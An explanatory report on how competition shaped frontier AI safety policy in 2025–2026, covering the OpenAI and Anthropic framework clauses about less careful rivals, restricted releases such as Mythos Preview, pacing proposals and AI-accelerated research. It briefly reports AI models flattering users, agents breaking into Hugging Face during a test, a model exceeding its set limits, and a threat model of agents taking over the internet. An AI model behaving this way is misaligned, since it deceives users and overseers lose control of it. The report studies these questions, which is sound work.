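ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, far more than any rival. OpenAI did not mention a competitor or a deadline in either account, so this is not a clear case of preemption. Running the same tests for longer would not have helped much, since none of them measured flattery. As with de Havilland's fatigue test, good results gave the company false confidence. But a company that updates its main product every couple of months has less time to investigate a vague warning, and one that competes for daily users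 has a reason to trust a measure of how much users like the product.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It scored better than OpenAI's best model on many tests, so OpenAI was behind on the measure researchers watched most closely. OpenAI was still ahead in customers, with more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week.

On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, three years after Google used the same phrase about ChatGPT. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an economics preprint that no journal has reviewed, Qi (2026) cites the episode as a predictable result of competition to be first. OpenAI moved people from other planned products to ChatGPT. According to press reports, it delayed products including advertising and assistants for shopping and health, so the code red also slowed some launches.

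OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and a month after GPT-5.1. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months. She said the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week. OpenAI published a safety document with the release, and no report has shown that it dropped a safety test.

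In a more worrying part of the memo, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the thumbs-up clicks that had helped make GPT-4o flatter people. The newspaper said he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that method. According to *The New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT had already told employees in October that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and had set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

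The threat may have been smaller than it looked. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025, in the same week as the reports about shorter testing. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger of such harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

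In a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements."

The idea is that a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases a model that gives anyone instructions for making a nerve agent. OpenAI's filters would still annoy legitimate chemists, but a terrorist would use the other model.

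OpenAI's conditions require it to first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then lower its safeguards only in the same area of danger, and only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than the one-line summary suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

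The clause applies regardless of who is ahead. A careless rival with a High-capability model could give OpenAI grounds to lower its safeguards even if OpenAI led by a year and could easily keep them.

Two other changes in the document affected testing more directly. OpenAI now gave testing fine-tuned versions of a model as an example of what it would do if it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it. This was narrower than its 2023 promise, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the one category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and would be handled through its rules for users and other work.

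Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Google DeepMind had already written something similar in its February 2025 framework, which said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's clause about a significant lead

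Anthropic went further in February 2026, but its policy had always had an exception. The first version, from September 2023, allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was near. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) extended the exception, in a footnote, to cases where any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models "would be small". It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

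The main text was much firmer. Anthropic promised to "pause training" of any model that became as capable during training as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

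Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. About the second, more demanding list, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which its promises depend on competitors:

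| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
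| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise to use a lead for safety applies only if the model is "highly capable". To qualify, it would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The first promise turns the idea that a leader has time to wait into company policy. The duty to delay is hard to trigger because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that nobody is close, which will be rare since companies know little about their rivals' unreleased models. The duty is also easy to end, as it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't define "significant", so a lead of six months might count for a delay of six weeks but not for one of a year.

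The appendix has no row for the most dangerous situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has not promised to pause in that case, though it added a sentence in April 2026 to make clear that it may. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also contained a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. This is a statement of intent that the company could meet by considering a pause, even if it then decided against one.

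The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify a decision by pointing to rivals. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must all approve it.

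Anthropic was one of the leading developers when it made the change, but it had no obvious lead over OpenAI and Google, which had released comparable models in the preceding weeks and months. Its own clause would probably not have required it to wait.

### Does restraint by one company help anybody?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It says that if one company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

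Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some protections that later models might need were also beyond any company acting alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was not yet possible.

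The argument about rivals is strongest for misuse and much weaker for accidents, in which a model escapes control or sabotages its developer. If three companies sell models that would help a terrorist and one withdraws its model, the terrorist can still use the other two. But if each company has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14%, and it falls to just under 10% if one company stops, even if the other two change nothing. Anthropic could reply that by stopping it would also lose its influence over the other two, but then it has to show that this influence outweighs the risk it adds.

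Restraint may also slow followers that copy the leader's models, as Chinese laboratories appear to do. This helps most when the company holding back is in the lead, and Anthropic retained a promise to delay in that case.

An Anthropic employee who took "significant responsibility" for the rewrite defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It acknowledges that Anthropic had still let people think it was committed to stopping even if other developers did not. Commenters disagreed about what the old promise had meant. One quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, under which a company would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready, and thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception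 for cases where rivals kept going.

Critics could also point to the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior AI researcher, one of the old policy's thresholds. Anthropic had already met the security standard for that threshold, but the next threshold would have required protection against theft by governments. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels to be open about what it could achieve. But it also dropped the promise shortly before keeping it would have become expensive. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

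### How two companies could each cite the other

The critics' most serious objection is that every company can make the same argument. Suppose the hypothetical companies Alder and Birch both adopt OpenAI's clause. Alder relies mainly on filters that block dangerous questions, and Birch on checking who its customers are. Each sincerely thinks that its own method is better and that the other's is not comparable. Alder loosens its filters, announces this and says that it is still safer than Birch. Birch then points to Alder's weaker filters and relaxes its own checks, and both companies have followed the rule without lying.

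OpenAI's conditions make this harder. If everyone agreed on how to measure safeguards, the promise to stay more protective than the rival would stop two companies from driving each other's safeguards down, because the more careful one could never drop to the other's level. Even then, a third company that ignored safety could lower the minimum for both. But there is no agreed measure. Anthropic concedes in its policy that companies' views of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and concludes that outside bodies, ideally with legal powers, should judge all of them.

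By early 2026 OpenAI had not announced that it was using its clause, and Anthropic said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". As far as outsiders could tell, neither company had yet used its clause to lower a particular safeguard. The shorter tests came before the clauses and did not depend on them, because OpenAI's framework did not specify how long a test should last.

In January 2026, California began to enforce a partial remedy, a law known as SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But because companies choose their own commitments and can be fined for breaking them, the law may also encourage them to commit to less. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI later published a separate compliance document too, and said that its Preparedness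 Framework included practices that went beyond the law's requirements.

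## Restricted releases and what rivals did, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said that it would not offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February, required it to delay a model only in narrow circumstances, and the company wrote in the model's safety document that the policy had not required the restriction.

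OpenAI and Google restricted models later in the year, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress. People who argue against restraint usually say that a rival will take advantage of it, and rivals had several chances to do so in 2026.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in, and at writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

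Defenders can use this ability too, but they need more time than attackers. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and wait for users to install it, which can take months. Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered the model to large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Google was also one of Anthropic's closest rivals, so Anthropic was not trying to hide the model from its competitors.

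The evidence for the danger was good but incomplete. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws until somebody had repaired them, so outsiders could not check the total. In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, showed the faulty code to several small models that anyone can download, and found that they could recognise some of the same flaws. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, but the result still suggests that part of the ability was less exclusive than Anthropic implied in its announcement.

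Anthropic also had a practical reason to limit the number of users. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, at five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and demand for Anthropic's existing models was already growing faster than its supply of computing power. A general release in April might have been hard to manage even if the model had been harmless.

### What the delay cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, bringing this class of model to general users. A suspension later interrupted access, but by November the company was selling an updated version, Fable 5.2.

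The public waited about two months after the April announcement, or four months counting from February, as Amodei does. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He was defending his company's record at the time, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

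But OpenAI's releases that spring support him. On 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users. The AI Security Institute found that it could also complete the simulated network attack, slightly less often than Mythos Preview. For several weeks, therefore, OpenAI was selling the public a model with nearly the same hacking ability as Mythos Preview, behind filters meant to block misuse, while Anthropic was selling the public no comparable model.

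OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it knew what Anthropic would decide, so the release was probably not a response to Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI still benefited from that restraint. A week after the Mythos announcement, it also copied part of Anthropic's approach by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests, to security workers whose identity it had checked.

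Defenders had a short head start, but the restriction did not keep out everyone without permission. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's access since the day of the announcement. A company that gives a model to dozens of organisations depends on the security of every one of them and of their suppliers.

### OpenAI and Google restrict their own models

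On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities.

Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI mainly restricted what people could use Astra for. OpenAI's method costs a leader much less, because customers can still pay for everything else the model does. But it relies on filters, and anyone who gets past them can use a model at the Critical level. Anyone left out of Project Glasswing first had to find a way to get access to Mythos Preview.

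OpenAI stopped its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its set limits. Choosing customers carefully would not have solved this, because the model could do more than it was asked even when an honest customer gave it an ordinary task.

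OpenAI shelved its new model less than a week after its main rival, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In May 2024 OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date for GPT-4o before the tests began, but this time the company dropped its launch date because of a bad test result. Two days after OpenAI shelved the model, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a new frontier model, and restricted access at first.

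| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, except from selected organisations |
| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Its strongest cyber functions, except from a small group of testers |
| 28 September | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned public release |
| 30 September | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | General access at launch |
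| 30 November | Anthropic, new frontier models | General release, until it is better at detecting misuse |

The last row gives the date on which Anthropic told the public about a halt that had already begun.

### Amodei's September essay

In a July letter, employees of AI companies had called for a slower pace. On 12 September Amodei, the head of a leading developer, made the same case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

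He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company trained and tested its models as it claimed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements could break laws that normally stop competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

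The order matters because a company that slows down, relying on a promise from the others, needs to know that they are keeping it. Evaluators inside each company could check this. They are also the only part of the plan that one company can adopt alone without losing much of its lead, and Anthropic committed to them immediately.

According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

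Support for a slowdown did not stop new products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Amodei had specified that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, so this did not break any promise he had made. But the essay called for everybody to go slower without saying by how much, so a company could endorse it and change very little.

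### Six weeks without a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and all later stages build on it. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

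Anthropic wanted the time to make the new model's weights harder to steal and to work on alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company now requires its most sensitive training to run on computer clusters that few employees can access. For alignment, it is reviewing its training data and the tasks its models practise on. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had found and repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that these included people who had led work on making models more capable.

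Anthropic had also stopped releasing its newest models generally until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today describes a delay to some of them. Business Today's account fits better with the updates to Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before researchers may use a new model to improve its successors.

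Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of that lead. Six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On that measure, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025.

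These are upper estimates, because a late start does not always mean an equally late finish. Anthropic has continued its smaller experiments, and it may enter January with a better plan for the training run than it would have had in November. But the company cannot easily replace a hundred experienced researchers, and their move may slow it for longer than the delay.

At the start of December pretraining was still due to begin in January.

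### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough. Diario TI notes that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so he could end them without breaking a promise.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. The filing said that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with its competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a danger and to the public as leadership. The filing is also the best evidence that the delay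 happened, because a false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

The money at stake makes suspicion reasonable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest ever. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9%. Investors may regard restraint as good for business, but other events that day could also explain the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also noticed Amodei's description in the essay of how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, written faster with Claude's help. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been responding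 to that sign of strength rather than to the delay.

Outside evaluators could answer much of the objection, since they could see the training schedule. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the developers have not fully kept their promise to admit them. He writes that letting evaluators in has been useful, but that companies have given them less access than an employee would have, in order to protect trade secrets.

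### Google's Gemini 4 Neon

If any rival took advantage of the opening, it was probably Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks Amodei's essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Google, the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Coding had been Anthropic's strongest market.

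Neon cannot have been a reaction to the essay of 30 November, which came 12 days later. Google could have learned of the delay on 26 October from Anthropic's filing, but it released Neon three weeks later, far too soon to have developed a frontier model in response. Neon was also the fourth release in about five weeks, which looks like a planned series. Google might have moved the launch forward by a few days or weeks after reading the filing, but there is no public evidence that it did.

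Anthropic's restraint made little difference to when Neon appeared, because Google was already preparing to release it. The restraint may matter more later. If Anthropic's newest models stay off general sale through the winter, Google can win customers with a weaker model than it would otherwise have needed. That had not clearly happened by late November, when Anthropic still had the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's general index. A ranking on coding alone is better evidence of which customers are likely to switch than of who leads overall.

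Google's behaviour also shows that a statement of support can mean little. After Hassabis backed the September essay, Google released almost one model a week. Also in September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei most wanted to slow. A defender of Google could answer that the company restricted Argon when announcing it, and that Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing products.

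### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people could lose control of even an AI that perfectly shared human values if its intelligence exceeded theirs by too much. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

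A limit requires a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

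The measure is hard to improve by training a model for a particular test, a common problem with benchmarks. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the measure is difficult to compare between companies. It also misses gains from methods such as o1's step-by-step reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

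Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman did not say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI paused training and testing of its best models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost". It complained that it could not tell whether other developers were being as careful, so it could not rule out that a rival was using the time to catch up. OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures as they change, although they are commercially sensitive. This would at least give rivals better information about its lead, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step toward a common one. However, outsiders cannot verify the figures because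 OpenAI calculates them with its own private code.

### Why Amodei wants a law

The clearest difference between the two proposals concerns who decides. OpenAI wants an agreement among developers. Amodei thinks that voluntary action is not enough, since one company that refuses to take part could endanger everybody. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

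1. A company would assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts to train it and when it starts to use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers it had licensed, would examine the models and could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every company would admit independent evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
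5. An agency could stop a model that had reached a given level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle is the hardest to apply, and Amodei proposed no particular levels, but it would change a leader's incentives more than the other principles would. At present, a developer that finishes its safety work late must choose between waiting and staying ahead. If an agency held back every model that lacked the required safeguards, a company would gain nothing from developing more capable models faster until its safety work had caught up.

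Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the requirements would bind a company that did not want to comply. He expects a careless developer could write a risk assessment that looks acceptable, and points out that Anthropic already produces one document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might develop more advanced AI first. Mowshowitz thinks there is more time because the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself instead of following others.

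### The charge that slowing down protects the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected to the second essay from the opposite side. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and then keep others out. He added that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Alberto records a related suspicion that the September essay was marketing for the coming share sale.

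Amodei expected this criticism, and wrote in September that people had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it whenever it called for regulation. The details of his second essay give him a fair defence. He would exempt small companies, leave American states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even when they have obeyed the rules. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite on the last two points.

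The waiting period would also burden the leading company most. Suppose a company called Alder has a model much more capable than anything before it, and a rival called Birch is six months behind. For up to 90 days, Alder's researchers would have to build the model's successor with older tools. Birch would gain on Alder during that time because it could still use its best models, which would not yet have reached the level that triggers the rule.

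Le Pogam's argument is stronger when applied to companies that do not exist yet. A start-up would be exempt only until it became good enough to compete. It would then need evaluators, auditors and an agency's approval just when it was short of money, while established developers would already have all three. The law would put start-ups at this disadvantage even if Amodei's motives were entirely good, which is a reason to make the tests cheap and to keep developers out of the agency that runs them.

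### How governments responded

The Chinese response to the September essay made the same charge on a larger scale. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The newspaper had some grounds for this. Amodei wants China to take part in safety agreements, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks these restrictions would allow the United States to slow down because they would slow China at the same time. To Beijing, they look like a plan to preserve the American lead, much as a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have done after the first American flight in 1968.

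President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. But later that month the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei credits the accord with encouraging evaluators across the industry, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone may go.

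That left the companies to set the pace. Anthropic tries to improve the industry by example. For instance, it asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Amodei says that leading by example works best for the company that is ahead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example without trying so hard to be first, since Amodei concedes that doing so has some effect from second place too.

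## Using unreleased models inside the company, 2026

A developer that keeps a model from the public gives up customers but can still use the model internally. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, according to people familiar with them, and Anthropic's staff were using theirs to build the next ones. A leader that restricts its releases may therefore appear to be making no progress while it uses its lead out of public view.

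### How a model speeds up work on its successor

Suppose the hypothetical company Alder is again six months ahead of Birch, and each new generation of models takes 12 months to develop without help from AI.

1. In January Alder finishes its first model and keeps it in-house.
2. Its researchers hand the model slow parts of their work, such as writing code, filtering training data and working out why an experiment failed. Research now goes 1.5 times as fast.
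3. The second model is ready after eight months, in September.
4. With the second model's help, research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. The third model takes six months and is ready the following March.

Birch finishes its first model in July. If it uses its models in the same way, it will have its second the following March and its third that September. Alder is still six months ahead, but six months now covers more progress. The lead was worth half a generation at the start, and by March it is worth a full generation, since Alder has its third model when Birch has just finished its second.

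Measured in months, the lead would grow only if Birch got less help from its models than Alder did. That could happen if Birch had fewer chips for running experiments, or if it had been relying on copying Alder. Chinese laboratories train partly on the outputs of American models, and those outputs are much harder to get when only the developer can use the model. A developer can therefore protect its lead better by keeping a model in-house than by selling access to it, though it loses revenue and what it would have learned from customers.

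Outsiders could easily misjudge this contest. If Alder published nothing, they would see only Birch's model in July and conclude that Birch was ahead.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic reported in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those percentages. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI also based its claim on its own measurements, and people still set the company's research priorities.

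Both claims concern who does the work, which is only loosely related to how soon the next model arrives. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks by taking on many small ones. The amount of code merged is a similarly weak measure of progress toward the next model. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this means researchers' useful output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

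A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains why a huge gain in one task can add little overall. If a task takes up a share *s* of the work and becomes *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes ten times as fast, the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

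The best evidence is METR's estimate, from an investigation between 12 August and 29 October, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Scores on Anthropic's own index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain.

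Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

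METR also had information that the public did not. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times in its document on a public model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

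Anthropic's share prospectus helps explain why a company would want to use its new models internally as early as possible. According to Freedom Bunker, the prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. On such a schedule, the company is already working on one model while it prepares another for release, so the model awaiting release can help develop the next one.

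### How strong is the loop?

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate does not directly contradict this, since METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and a doubling measured over one year may not last.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets extra requirements for a model that can compress two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already. However, METR measured the speed-up against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the pace from 2018 to 2024.

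The case for a large acceleration was weaker in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Outside estimates at the time put Mythos on the existing trend. By November, Todd thought that extrapolating from Anthropic's newer internal data suggested Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That projection depends on a few months' trend continuing.

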